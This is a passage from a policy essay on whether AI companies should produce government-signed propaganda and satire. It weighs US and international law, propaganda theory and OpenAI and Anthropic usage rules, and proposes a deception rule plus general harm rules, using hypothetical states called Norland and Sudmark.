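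*303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) is closer to the embassy's request because it concerned work made to order. The Court held that Colorado couldn't make a web designer create wedding websites that expressed a message she disagreed with. An illustrator could use the same reasoning to turn down Norland. An AI company would first have to persuade a court that its model's drawing, or its refusal to let the model draw, is the company's own expression.

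Courts haven't settled whose speech an AI model's output is. It could be the speech of the press officer who uses the model as a writing tool, the speech of the company that made choices in training it, or nobody's speech until a person adopts it. In her *Moody* concurrence, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform still makes an expressive choice if it tells an AI system to remove "hateful" posts and relies on the system to determine what counts as hateful. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a wrongful-death case against the chatbot company Character Technologies declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech.

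These uncertainties give companies a practical reason to write their rules down. If staff at OpenAI decided that the company wouldn't ridicule private citizens for governments, and explained why, a refusal under that rule would look like an editorial choice. A refusal is harder to defend as the company's opinion when the model mocks one president but refuses to mock another, and nobody at the company can say why.

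The embassy's claim is weak under any of these theories. If the drawing is the user's speech, the claim is weak because the user is a foreign government. If it is the company's speech, the company can decide what to draw. But *Moody* doesn't settle which choice the company should make, and a right to refuse isn't in itself a good reason to refuse.

### A spending ban that covers signed propaganda

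American law restricts government propaganda whether or not it is concealed. Since 1951, Congress has barred agencies from spending federal money on "publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" that it hasn't authorised. The statute doesn't define propaganda, according to *Propaganda* (2025), from Senator Schiff's office. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, interprets the ban as covering three kinds of material.

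| Kind | GAO's test | Material that broke the ban | Material that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert propaganda | The agency hides its role or misleads people about the source | A commentator whom the Education Department paid without making sure audiences knew | A post from an agency's official account |
| Self-aggrandisement | The agency emphasises its own importance or seeks praise for itself | A presidential advisory committee's hiring of a publicity expert | A Defense Department post calling its flyover "epic" |
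| Purely partisan material | The material is entirely political and has no connection with official business | A contract to assess whether news coverage showed the Republican Party as committed to education | An agency's boast that Democrats "couldn't block" a nominee |

The paid commentator was Armstrong Williams. GAO's *Department of Education—Contract to Obtain Services of Armstrong Williams* (2005) found covert propaganda because the department had contracted for regular comments on its schools law without ensuring disclosure. Protect Democracy's *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda* (2026) describes a more recent case. In 2015 GAO faulted the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a social media campaign in which supporters posted a message that the agency had written but that did not identify its role. This resembles the case of the ministry whose civil servants share its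 video from their own accounts. Under GAO's reading, a real person with a real account can still spread covert propaganda if the agency hides its part in the message.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) gives agencies plenty of room when they openly attribute their messages, and the ban on propaganda doesn't require balance. GAO's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency—Application of a Publicity or Propaganda Provision* (2019) found that the EPA's boast about Democrats on its official Twitter account was allowed because it told the public about the agency's new deputy head, even if the dig at them was unnecessary. GAO's *Executive Agencies—Communications about the 2019 Fourth of July Events* (2020) similarly concluded that agencies could describe a celebration enthusiastically without praising themselves.

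Protect Democracy explains that spending money on forbidden propaganda also violates the Antideficiency Act, which prohibits agencies from spending money that Congress hasn't given them. Employees who knowingly and wilfully violate the Act risk a fine of up to $5,000 and two years in prison. There is no minimum amount of spending, so even a retweet could count.

The ban faced an unusually public test before the 2026 midterm elections, when the Department of Homeland Security spent $20 million on campaign-style television advertisements glorifying President Trump. The advertisements drew criticism from both parties, according to PBS News' *Homeland Security spending $20M in taxpayer funds for pro-Trump ads* (2026). The money came from a fund for commemorating border security through activities such as memorials and award ceremonies. One advertisement, "Final Battle", reused footage from Trump's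 2024 campaign. Each advertisement openly identified its sponsor, ending with the words "Paid for by the U.S. Government", as the watchdog group Common Cause (2026) noted in its complaint to a federal court in New York.

The White House defended the advertisements as public service announcements, but on 11 October Judge Jennifer Rochon in New York ordered it to cancel any that remained (CBS News, *Trump administration ordered to cancel taxpayer-funded TV ads*, 2026). By then they had run 13,972 times at an estimated cost of $12.6 million, according to the plaintiffs' figures (Free Speech Center, *Common Cause v. Department of Homeland Security*, 2026). At the end of October the government also had to take down three ads that appeared to serve political or propaganda purposes (LAist, *Judge orders 3 taxpayer-funded Trump administration ads to be pulled from TV*, 2026). In Washington, Judge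 Loren AliKhan temporarily blocked five ads on 28 October, finding that the spending had probably violated the propaganda ban (Law360, *DC Judge Finds Trump Ads Likely Broke Propaganda Ban*).

Neither judge imposed a longer ban once the election had passed. AliKhan refused because the Democratic National Committee (DNC) could no longer show irreparable harm. ABC News' *Judge declines to issue a long-term ban on taxpayer-funded, pro-Trump ads* (2026) reports that she thought the Democrats hadn't shown they were likely to win, but Raw Story's *'Doubtful' judge buries a bombshell in ruling on Trump's government-funded ads* (2026) quotes her opinion as saying that nothing in it should "cast doubt on the DNC's likelihood of success on the merits". The parties have until 9 December to propose what happens next, and the judges haven't made a final decision on whether the advertisements were illegal.

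These cases show that a democracy can have good reasons to restrict openly attributed propaganda. Taxpayers who oppose the president shouldn't have to pay for his campaign message, and the party in power shouldn't be able to use the treasury against its rivals. The Free Speech Center calls the dispute "First Amendment-adjacent". That seems right, because the courts were enforcing Congress's control of public money rather than banning the message, and Trump could have broadcast "Final Battle" with campaign funds.

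Ridicule of a foreign leader doesn't fit any of GAO's three kinds of banned propaganda very well. Suppose the State Department published, under its own name, a drawing of Sudmark's president as a clockwork general. The department wouldn't be hiding its role or praising itself, and it usually wouldn't be helping an American party. The ban also applies only within the United States, so it wouldn't cover an American embassy that posted the drawing for people in Sudmark.

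### War propaganda and the ban on RT

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on the subject, gives everyone the right to seek, receive and impart ideas "regardless of frontiers". A state may restrict this right only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, or public health or morals. The treaty gives the right to people and obliges states to respect it. A Sudmark student can therefore invoke Article 19 to look at the clockwork general, but Norland can't invoke it to stop Sudmark from interfering with the Norland embassy's account.

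Article 20 requires states to prohibit by law "any propaganda for war", as well as advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. It makes no exception for speakers who identify themselves. The UN committee's General Comment 11 (1983) defines war propaganda as propaganda that threatens or results in aggression or another breach of the peace contrary to the UN Charter. Arguing for a country's right to defend itself is allowed. The committee also expects governments to refrain from such propaganda themselves.

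Norland's thousand signed posts a day defending its blockade are much closer to war propaganda than a cartoon of a clockwork general, which doesn't qualify merely because it is hostile. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression lists the blockade of another state's ports as an example, so the posts could count as war propaganda unless Norland was lawfully defending itself. An AI company would have to judge whether the blockade was legal before it could apply the rule, and the two governments would certainly disagree about that.

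Many democracies also distrust Article 20. The United States ratified the treaty in 1992 with a reservation that Article 20 doesn't require it to restrict free speech. The phrase "war propaganda" is easy to abuse, since a government at war may want to use it against anyone who publishes the enemy's case.

In March 2022, the month after Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Union temporarily banned several openly state-funded media outlets, including RT's French channel. The EU's justification was that Russia had manipulated the facts through media it controlled directly or indirectly, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 132/22* (2022). RT France argued that the ban violated its freedom of expression, among other rights.

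In July 2022, the EU General Court rejected RT France's challenge to the ban on its broadcasts (*Judgment of the General Court*, 2022). According to Courthouse News, the court reasoned that the ban was likely to protect public order and security and "preserve the integrity of democratic debate". It placed great weight on RT France's support for the invasion of Ukraine. Viewers knew that Russia paid for the channel, so a rule against hidden sources would not have justified the ban.

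Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof (2022), in *Case Law, EU*, raised "serious questions" about the judgment's use of European and international law on free expression. Summarising the criticism, Ó Fathaigh explains that the court stressed that the ban was temporary, although it was due to last until Russia's aggression ended. Baade, in *EU Sanctions Against Propaganda for War*, described the prohibition of war propaganda as the "only viable justification" for the measures. His argument would make the precedent much narrower, supporting action against a signed broadcast that promotes an illegal invasion but not against a broadcaster merely because it is biased or Russian.

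Courts have also treated audiences differently. In *Lamont*, the intended recipient of a magazine won in his own right. In a later challenge to the Russian media ban, the General Court held that applicants not named in the measures had no standing to sue, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. It also accepted the argument that wartime disinformation justified the restriction.

AI companies aren't parties to the UN treaty, but the nonbinding UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, endorsed by the Human Rights Council in 2011, do apply to them. Under these principles, companies should avoid causing or contributing to human rights abuses and try to prevent abuses directly linked to their products. They should prioritize the most severe harms, judging severity by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone.

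A company following these principles would give little weight to the embassy's wishes, because governments don't have human rights. It would focus on the people who might see the cartoon and the person it mocks. The principles could therefore support refusing to mock an exile whose relatives still live in Norland, even if the embassy signed the drawing.

### Is satire only for the powerless?

The American columnist Molly Ivins called satire "traditionally the weapon of the powerless against the powerful". If that is why societies protect it, a government has a poor claim to the same protection. A cartoonist who mocks a president has only a pen and risks angering someone with police, prosecutors and tax inspectors. In *Hustler*, the Supreme Court defended cartooning with examples of artists who had attacked politicians, including Thomas Nast, whose drawings helped to ruin the corrupt New York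 politician William Tweed. It would be odd to use this tradition to protect politicians who mock their critics.

History strongly supports the argument. *Krokodil*, a satirical magazine issued by the Soviet Communist Party's publishing house, openly served the state. In January 1953 it published cartoons ridiculing a group of mostly Jewish doctors whom Stalin's government had falsely accused of plotting to murder Soviet leaders. The doctors were already in prison. The cartoons were more frightening because readers knew the state was behind them.

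But the argument mainly shows that the state has no right to make jokes with public money. *Lamont* established that the audience's interest in hearing the state doesn't depend on the state having that right. The American philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn argued in 1948 that free speech exists less to let everyone speak than to ensure that everything worth saying gets said, because citizens need to hear it to govern themselves. Even stupid official mockery shows people whom their government despises and how it treats opponents. The White House's altered photograph would be much weaker evidence of a political prosecution if an anonymous account had posted it.

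This reply is a good argument against banning official jokes, but a weaker one for an AI company to produce them. Norland can reach the people of Sudmark without ChatGPT, and those people lose very little if its embassy has to find an illustrator. A private satirist who has no budget and can't draw loses much more when a model refuses. Free expression therefore gives the company a stronger reason to help the satirist than the embassy.

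This doesn't mean the company should turn every government away. When Ukraine's official account posted a cartoon of Putin on the day he invaded, Ukraine was the weaker party, and its target was one of the most powerful men in the world. A small town's council may have less power than the billionaire it mocks. The traditional defence of satire depends on who is mocking whom, and a rule based only on whether a government's name is on the drawing would treat Ukraine's joke about Putin the same as *Krokodil*'s jokes about the imprisoned doctors.

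## Which reasons for refusing survive when nothing is hidden?

Several reasons for refusing a government's request still apply when it signs its propaganda and misleads nobody. Most of them concern hatred or a state's treatment of people who can't answer back, so hardly any apply to the cartoon of Sudmark's president as a clockwork general.

A company can put each reason to three tests:

- Openness: does the reason still apply when the government names itself and nothing in the material misleads? If not, the objection is really to deception.
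- Private speakers: would the reason apply equally to a citizen or a charity that made the same thing? If so, a general rule is enough. If not, the company needs a rule about states and has to explain what makes them different.
- Even-handedness: can the company apply the reason without favouring some governments? If its staff must first decide which government is in the right, their decisions will probably follow their own sympathies.

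| Reason for refusing | Applies to signed material that misleads nobody? | Applies equally to private speakers? | Can a company be even-handed? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False content | No | Yes | Yes, for claims it can check | Already in the deception rule |
| Fake likeness | No, except for intimate images | Yes | Yes | Mostly in the deception rule |
| Manipulation | Yes | Yes | Only in narrow cases | Sound in theory, but too political for a broad rule |
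| Incitement and dehumanisation | Yes | Yes | Yes, with effort | General rule against hatred and violence |
| Volume | Yes | Yes | Mostly | General limit on quantity and tailoring |
| Precaution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Temporary limit on quantity |
| Choice of customers | Yes | Yes | No | A rule about customers, not propaganda |
| Complicity | Yes | Not entirely | Only for specific abuses | Narrow rule about states |
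| Support for an unlawful war | Yes | No | Only with an independent finding | Narrow rule about states |
| Humiliation of a private person | Yes, more strongly | No | Yes | Rule about states |

### What a deception rule already covers

A government's name can make a falsehood more harmful. If Norland's transport ministry announced that a bridge had collapsed, drivers would be more likely to believe it than if a stranger said so. That is a good reason to refuse to write a false announcement, but it doesn't apply if the bridge really has collapsed.

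But companies are poor judges of disputed facts. Someone can check a claim about a bridge, but no one can look up whether Sudmark "provoked" a trade quarrel. Anthropic forbids misleading information as well as falsehood, and if it treated every one-sided account as misleading, it would have to refuse most campaign speeches. A company should refuse to fabricate evidence or state things it can show to be false, but it should leave arguments about blame to the governments and their critics.

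A fake likeness may lead viewers to think the scene is real, and the person shown may object to the use of their face. OpenAI puts its likeness rule under privacy, which suggests concern for the person shown. But the rule probably wouldn't cover Norland's video of the weeping president if the video carried a large, permanent AI label. The president might still hate it, but he would have much the same complaint about an actor playing him on television.

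The label has to be visible. OpenAI is adding an invisible watermark to its images that can survive a screenshot. This helps investigators, but someone scrolling past the image won't see it.

Intimate images are an exception. Both companies ban them when the person shown hasn't consented. A fake nude of the president would be unacceptable even with a label, because it would harm him even if nobody thought it was real.

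### Propaganda that uses an ideal against itself

The best argument that openness isn't enough comes from *Propaganda Defined*, a chapter of Stanley's *How Propaganda Works* (2015). Stanley rejects the common assumptions that propaganda must be false and that the propagandist must be insincere. An American politician who warns that "there are Muslims among us" is stating a fact, and may really be afraid, but is still using the fact to frighten people.

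Stanley divides political propaganda by its effect on the ideals it invokes. Supporting propaganda uses emotion or other nonrational means to advance an ideal, as when a government uses its flag to strengthen patriotism. Undermining propaganda invokes an ideal to win support for something that tends to erode that ideal. In Stanley (2016), *Precis of How Propaganda Works*, one example is the American South, which defended secession in the name of freedom while enslaving people. The audience misses the contradiction because of what Stanley calls a flawed ideology, a set of beliefs, in this case racism, that keeps people from learning something important.

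Suppose Norland's justice ministry releases a signed cartoon called "Free Speech for Norland". The ministry draws foreign-owned newspapers as gags over citizens' mouths and asks viewers to support closing them. Nobody could mistake the drawings for footage, and the newspapers really are foreign-owned. Viewers know who made the film, but they may not notice that the ministry is asking them to defend free speech by shutting newspapers. A rule against deception would not prohibit this film, although the film could do far more damage than the clockwork general.

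Stanley's account passes the openness test better than almost any other. It also applies to private speakers, such as his example of oil companies that set up "science" institutes to promote anti-science policies. But it is hard to apply even-handedly, because a company would have to decide which ideologies are flawed. Norland's ministry would reply that foreign tycoons are the real threat to free speech, and some democracies do restrict foreign ownership of broadcasters. Stanley accepts that accusations of propaganda will always be political, which is harder for a company to accept than for a philosopher because the company has to answer both Norland and Sudmark.

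The clockwork general cartoon shows how hard the judgement would be. It mocks militarism, so it appeals to the ideal of peace. The cartoon may support that ideal if Sudmark has just invaded Norland but undermines it if Norland is about to invade Sudmark, and the press officer's request would be the same in either case.

Stanley also thinks some propaganda is good. He accepts cigarette warnings designed to scare people because citizens have tacitly asked a health ministry to warn them. He also praises *Shuffle Along*, a 1921 Broadway show that attracted white audiences with racial stereotypes and then used jazz to show them how much the stereotypes left out. A company that refused everything that appeals to emotion would have to refuse both.

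Other philosophers dispute Stanley's account itself. *The Defectiveness of Propaganda* argues that political propaganda is always bad, and that Stanley is wrong to count legitimate public communication as propaganda. This would exclude cigarette warnings, but a company would still have to decide which messages were legitimate. Leiter and Leiter, in *Not Your Grandfather's Propaganda*, complain that Stanley isn't writing about propaganda in the sense most readers know. Hyska (2023), in *Against Irrationalism in the Theory of Propaganda*, rejects the view, held by Stanley and many others, that all propaganda depends on irrationality.

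A company shouldn't extend its deception rule to cover Stanley's concern by adopting a view he takes from Immanuel Kant, that manipulating people without engaging their reason is a kind of deception. Stanley doesn't rely on Kant's theory himself. Much advertising would count as deceptive under it, so the term would no longer distinguish a forged document from a car commercial.

OpenAI's much narrower rule against using its services to exploit people's vulnerabilities is workable. If Norland's defence ministry wanted signed messages for newly bereaved parents, written to use their grief to stop them asking how their sons had died, OpenAI could refuse without deciding whether the war was just. It could apply the same rule to a funeral company that wanted to use parents' grief to sell coffins.

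### Incitement and dehumanisation

Hateful propaganda doesn't become safer when it is openly attributed to a government. Stanley discusses Victor Klemperer, a scholar of Jewish origin who lived through Nazi rule and recorded its language. When Klemperer challenged a young Hitler supporter who had once lived in his house, the man told him not to worry, because the attacks on Jews were "only there for propaganda purposes". Knowing they were propaganda led the man to take them less seriously. Stanley thinks this is the particular danger of propaganda under a totalitarian government, where people can easily tell what is official but not which parts of it the government means.

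Hatefulness is a reason to refuse a request from anyone. Anthropic forbids promoting hateful behaviour or discrimination on grounds that include religion, ethnicity and national origin, and OpenAI forbids hate-based violence. A drawing of the people of Sudmark as rats is just as hateful from a private citizen as from Norland's embassy, although Norland's government has an army and is better able to act on that hatred.

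Depicting a whole people as vermin is different from caricaturing a politician, even though caricature often dehumanises its subject too. Cartoonists have drawn politicians as pigs and poodles for centuries, and the clockwork general is a machine. But that cartoon attacks one powerful man for how he behaves, and suggests nothing about how anyone should treat other people from Sudmark. Drawing them as rats implies that all of them are vermin, including the children. A company can distinguish the two by looking at who the picture is about, without knowing who asked for it.

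Applying the rule fairly takes work, because models have treated requests to attack different religions differently. A company can check for this by swapping the group named in a request. If its model refuses to draw the people of Sudmark as rats but agrees to draw the people of Norland that way, that is a fault in the model rather than the rule.

### The volume a state can produce

Klincewicz, Alfano and Fard (2025) argue in *Slopaganda* that AI changes propaganda mainly by increasing how much of it people can produce. They coined "slopaganda" for unwanted AI-generated content that people spread to manipulate beliefs for political ends. It differs from older propaganda in scale, scope and speed, and its makers can tailor it to small groups or even individuals, whereas a newspaper looks the same to every reader.

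The quantity of propaganda could affect people in several ways. Repetition makes a statement seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Refuting a claim usually takes much more effort than making it, so critics can fall behind. People who have too much to read may pay attention to whatever is most alarming. Even a tiny effect on each person could matter in a close election.

Propaganda doesn't require deception. Klincewicz and colleagues point out that it can redirect attention by amplifying true information. For example, Norland's embassy could publish a thousand accurate, signed reports of petty crime in Sudmark every day, and readers abroad might conclude that Sudmark was dangerous.

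But their argument doesn't apply to single posts by famous accounts, which their definition of slopaganda excludes. For example, it excludes the AI images Donald Trump posted in 2024 suggesting that Taylor Swift had endorsed him, because they relied on his enormous audience rather than on mass production and targeting. For the same reason, one cartoon on an embassy's account isn't slopaganda, and neither are most of the White House's memes.

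A single image can have a large effect. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says attention matters most in this kind of propaganda, according to Axios' *The first AI-era war is a "slopaganda" battle to control memes* (2026). He says familiar imagery, such as Lego figures or video games, can reach people who would otherwise ignore the war. If he is right, a limit on quantity would have done little about the most successful official ridicule of 2026.

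Signing many posts also makes them less useful as propaganda. Daepp and colleagues concluded from their interviews that AI's main risk was efficiency, not realism. They describe "AIPasta", in which a model rewords one message many times so that the copies look authentic. An embassy that puts its seal on every copy loses that effect because readers can see that the copies share a source. It can still use what Daepp and colleagues call "precision propaganda", which tailors messages to narrow audiences.

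A limit on volume should apply to everyone, because a rich businessman can flood a country with propaganda as thoroughly as a ministry can. Even if the limit treated all governments alike, it would help some more than others, since a state that owns three television channels could manage without AI, while a poor one might depend on it. A badly written limit could also stop a health ministry from sending vaccination reminders in forty languages. The argument supports limiting mass-produced, tailored persuasion, but not refusing to draw the general.

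### More time to adapt

OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messaging is already a limit of this kind. Tech Policy Press says the ban is presumably a response to concerns such as microtargeting. OpenAI gives a broader reason, that people and institutions need more time to adapt to AI. It also refuses to run political advertisements on its own platform, although such advertisements usually name their sponsor.

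Precaution makes sense when nobody knows how large an effect will be and an election can't be rerun. It applies equally to signed and anonymous messages, and to governments and private speakers. OpenAI can also apply it without deciding whose cause is better.

Its weakness is that it can justify almost any limit as long as people remain uncertain. OpenAI hasn't announced what evidence would lead it to lift the ban. Anthropic defended its old ban on political advocacy in a similar way before withdrawing it. Daepp and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on forecasts. Before the 2024 elections, many experts expected a "deluge" of deepfakes, but people used AI to fake political events less than researchers had predicted.

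OpenAI has also changed its position on persuasion. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the dangers covered by its Preparedness Framework, its system for managing severe risks, and Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected. A company can consistently decide that persuasion is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and still want to prevent its use in mass campaigning. But the change makes a permanent ban harder to defend by precaution alone.

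OpenAI's campaign rule also doesn't cover a thousand AI messages a day about a blockade, but if people need time to adapt to AI campaign messages about candidates, they presumably need it for these too. Precaution is a fair reason to limit quantity temporarily, provided the company sets a date to review the limit, but a poor reason to refuse one cartoon, because people have had centuries to adapt to cartoons.

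### A company's choice of customers

A company could refuse without any of these arguments, simply because it would rather not work for Norland. An illustrator can turn down a commission because she dislikes the client, and an AI company's employees may feel the same way. This reason survives the openness test because it doesn't depend on the material's content or on who signed it. With some legal exceptions, a company could refuse private customers for the same reason.

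An AI company might refuse government work on the grounds that it can choose its customers, as an illustrator can. This reason is not even-handed, because choosing customers means preferring some to others. AI companies' preferences also matter more than one illustrator's, because a few companies control most of the best models.

Neither company claims complete freedom to choose its customers in its usage policy. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access in order to protect its service or other people. Anthropic says its policy doesn't categorically prohibit any industry or line of business that follows its rules, so a public relations agency that writes for ministries isn't excluded just for doing that work. A company that doesn't want Norland as a customer should close the account. If it refused the cartoon but helped the same embassy with a wine-tasting invitation, it would suggest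 that something was wrong with the cartoon.

### Complicity, and a rule already written for states

Anthropic has a rule specifically about governments, which forbids using Claude to find particular content to censor for a government organisation. The rule doesn't depend on deception, so an interior ministry would break it even if it censored openly. A private forum may use Claude to moderate its own posts. The rule names no country, although Anthropic can adjust its restrictions by contract for some governments.

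The ministry differs from the forum in its power. Someone banned from the forum can discuss roses elsewhere, but a government can silence people across a whole country and punish them for trying again. The private-speaker test requires this kind of explanation, which can also support other rules about states.

One reason that might survive is a rule against complicity. Suppose Norland tortures prisoners, and its embassy asks for the clockwork general cartoon. A government that makes foreigners laugh may seem less frightening than it is, so the company would be helping it a little, even though the cartoon is honest.

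The objection is that the embassy's paper supplier also helps it a little, as does a model that translates its visa forms. If Norland's record is bad enough to make it wrong to help with a cartoon about another country's president, it seems to make it wrong to translate the visa forms too. The company would also have to rank governments by cruelty, and it would be under pressure to judge its home country's government leniently.

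Complicity is a much better reason when the material itself contributes to an abuse. Suppose Norland has arrested the leaders of a dock strike, and a week before their trial the justice ministry asks for a funny film depicting them as rats leaving a ship. The film could help deny them a fair hearing, much as *Krokodil*'s cartoons of the imprisoned doctors supported Stalin's persecution of them. A company could refuse such a request from any government that was prosecuting the people it wanted to mock, without having to judge Norland's prisons in general.

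### Support for an unlawful war

A government needs public support to keep fighting, so a company that helps it win support for an invasion may share some responsibility for the deaths, even if every post is signed and accurate. This reason for refusing is stronger when the user is a government than when it is a private person. A newspaper columnist who defends Norland's blockade is giving an opinion about the war, while the ministry is waging the war and may be using its posts to prolong it.

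Deciding which wars are unlawful is difficult, as it is under the UN treaty's ban on war propaganda. An American company might recognise aggression by Iran much more easily than aggression by the United States, especially after the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing its terms.

The company could wait for a finding by an independent body such as the International Court of Justice, or for a vote of the UN General Assembly. It shouldn't rely only on the UN Security Council, where five countries can veto any resolution against themselves. Courts are slow and votes are political, so the rule would often have no effect in the first weeks of a war, when propaganda may matter most. Waiting is still better than having the company's own trust and safety team decide who started the war.

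The rule should also be limited to material that justifies the attack or urges people to support it. Once there was a finding against the blockade, the rule would cover Norland's posts calling the blockade lawful. It wouldn't cover the clockwork general, which ridicules the enemy's leader without defending the blockade. A wider rule would stop both sides, including the one that was invaded, from making jokes.

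### When a state mocks a private person

Suppose a nurse in Norland complains on television about hospital queues. The next day the health ministry posts a cartoon of her as a dripping tap that nobody can turn off. The ministry signs the cartoon, which is obviously a drawing and makes no false claim. A company still has a good reason to refuse to draw it, because the ministry runs the hospital where she works.

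The ministry's signature makes the harm worse. Like Huang, Hyska treats some propaganda as evidence of the speaker's power, and argues in *Propaganda, Irrationality, and Group Agency* that people are rational to take it seriously. Because the cartoon comes from the ministry, the nurse knows that people who can affect her career are angry with her, and every other nurse who was thinking of complaining knows it too.

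A newspaper cartoonist who drew the same picture would be unkind, but couldn't transfer her to the night shift, as the government could. General rules against bullying cover persistent harassment by private people, but may not cover a single official joke, even though one may be enough to silence her. OpenAI forbids using its services to interfere with people's exercise of human rights, including free expression, but a model would have to infer that a drawing of a tap could do that, whereas a rule about states could make it explicit.

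Governments sometimes have good reasons to name private people, so the rule needs to cover only ridicule and abuse. The police publish pictures of fugitives, and a ministry must be able to answer its critics. If the nurse got the length of the queues wrong, the ministry can publish the right figures, and a model should help it do so.

Deciding who counts as private is harder, because a protest leader may be famous, and a billionaire who holds no office may be more powerful than a small town's council. A better guide than fame is whether the government has power over the person or their family that they can't match. This test protects the nurse and an exiled journalist whose parents still live in Norland, but not Sudmark's president, who has an army and a press office and can commission a cartoon in reply.

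A company can apply this rule to every government because the rule depends on the government's relationship to its target, not on whether the government is an ally. The White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong would break the rule even if the tears were labeled as AI-generated.

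## How could a company write and apply the line?

A company could forbid deception and a short list of harms, apply those rules to every customer, and otherwise let governments publish material under their own names. This section is analysis, not a description of any company's policy.

The main practical difficulty is still timing, because a model has to answer Norland's embassy before the embassy signs anything.

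### What a company can check

A company can confirm that a customer is a government. OpenAI already offers special access to its cyber-defence models to voting-system makers registered with the US Election Assistance Commission, and Anthropic has verification programmes for people who work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Neither company's usage policy describes a similar programme for government press offices, but one wouldn't be hard to design. An embassy could apply from its official email address and list the accounts on which it publishes.

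Verification would establish who was asking for the drawing, but not where it would end up. The press officer who runs the embassy's account could also run Sudmark Mothers for Peace. A ministry that wanted to stay hidden wouldn't apply for verification. It could hire an advertising agency, and the AI company would see only the agency.

A contract could require Norland to name itself on everything it publishes. OpenAI already attaches written terms to some of the exceptions it grants. If Norland broke the requirement, the company would have a clear reason to close the account. But the company would first have to find out about the breach, and Anthropic has admitted that it can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude.

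The user's stated purpose is weak evidence because it is easy to lie about. The requested text can be better evidence. If a ministry requests a comment that begins "As a mother of three in Sudmark", the wording itself presents the ministry's message as a private person's. A model can refuse to write false testimony for a ministry without knowing where anyone will post it, though it has to allow for novelists who request similar text for fiction.

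A company can check whether published material came from its own products. OpenAI has a public tool that checks images, audio files and PDFs for hidden signals that its products leave. If the tool finds a signal in an image, an OpenAI product almost certainly made it, but an image with no detected signal may still have come from OpenAI because signals can be lost. OpenAI also warns that a match doesn't mean the image is accurate or appears in the right context.

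The tool doesn't identify the customer either. OpenAI's investigators can compare a suspicious post with the company's own records, but a reader in Sudmark can't.

A company should therefore demand more proof where a hidden sponsor could do more harm. If Norland secretly gives the clockwork general cartoon to its fake peace group, the company has good reason to close the account afterwards, but the risk of this happening doesn't justify making every embassy prove its honesty before it gets a cartoon. A thousand letters from invented citizens are different because they are deceptive wherever Norland sends them.

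### Four ways to write the rule

Each design wrongly refuses some requests and wrongly helps with others. In the table, a refusal counts as wrong if no reason to refuse still applies when the source is disclosed, and help counts as wrong if at least one does.

| Design | Who is wrongly refused | Who is wrongly served |
|---|---|---|
| Deception rule only | A satirist whose obvious parody the model mistakes for a fake | A ministry that mocks a nurse, or draws a whole people as rats, under its own name |
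| Deception rule plus harm rules for everyone | Cartoonists, if the harm rules are too broad | A ministry whose honest-looking film undermines free speech without breaking a specific rule |
| Ban on political persuasion at scale | A tenants' group that wants signed letters for each neighbourhood about a ballot measure | A ministry that needs only one cruel picture |
| Ban on state propaganda | A health ministry promoting vaccines; an invaded country mocking the invader | A political party, a billionaire or a ministry that hides its identity |

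A rule that bans only deception is the easiest to apply even-handedly. It also has a precedent in European policy. *Disinformation Dilemma* reports that in 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, excluded satire, parody and "clearly identified partisan news and commentary" from its definition of disinformation. But a company with no other rule would have to help the health ministry ridicule the nurse.

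Adding harm rules fixes this if the company words them carefully. Anthropic's ban on humiliating individuals, read literally, would stop the clockwork general as well as the cartoon of the nurse. A more precise version could read:

- Don't hide or falsify who is behind a message, fabricate evidence, or present invented scenes as real.
- Don't dehumanise a people, threaten anyone, or celebrate the killing or suffering of real people.
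- Don't ridicule or abuse a person over whom you, or the body you work for, have power that they can't match. You may still correct what they said.
- Otherwise, you may mock politicians, governments and other powerful people, whoever you are.

The rule about power would mostly restrict governments, but it would also stop a mine owner from mocking a striking miner, so a company could apply it to every customer. A company that accepts the argument about unlawful wars could add a clause that takes effect once an independent body has ruled against the government concerned.

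This design would still help Norland's justice ministry make "Free Speech for Norland". That is a serious error, but the company couldn't avoid it without taking sides in Norland's politics.

A practical advantage of banning persuasion at scale is that a company can count how many versions a customer requests instead of guessing who will sign them. OpenAI also bans connecting campaign messages to outside distribution tools, and it may be able to detect those connections before anything reaches the public. A customer can still split the work between several accounts or companies. A ban on scale would also miss single images such as the White House's altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong.

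A ban on state propaganda would be hard to apply because the company would have to decide whether a public broadcaster is part of the state and whether a tourism advertisement is propaganda. Explosive Media, which calls the Iranian government a customer but claims to be independent, might not be covered. The ban would also punish honesty, because an embassy that registered under its own name would be refused a cartoon, while an employee who asked for the same cartoon from a personal account would probably get it.

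The deception rule, combined with harm rules that apply to everyone, leads to the least serious errors. A company could add a temporary limit on quantity, but should keep it separate so that nobody mistakes a large mailing for a dishonest one.

### Tools between refusal and compliance

Instead of refusing Norland's request or fulfilling it exactly, a company can sometimes mark the file as AI-made, change its style, or require Norland to identify itself.

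C2PA is a technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. It attaches a signed record to a file. The record can show who issued it and how someone made or edited the file. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the record can disappear when somebody uploads, resizes or screenshots the file. OpenAI therefore also adds Google's hidden SynthID watermark, which is more durable but carries less information.

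Most viewers won't see either signal unless a platform turns it into a label, and platforms often don't. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on five large platforms, which correctly labelled only 169. Indicator ran a second test with more than 200 items in March 2026 and again found inconsistent results, which it reported in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*.

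One cause is that platforms don't all read the same metadata. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, reports that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI tool that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. If Norland's realistic video needs a label, the ministry should therefore make the label visible in the video itself.

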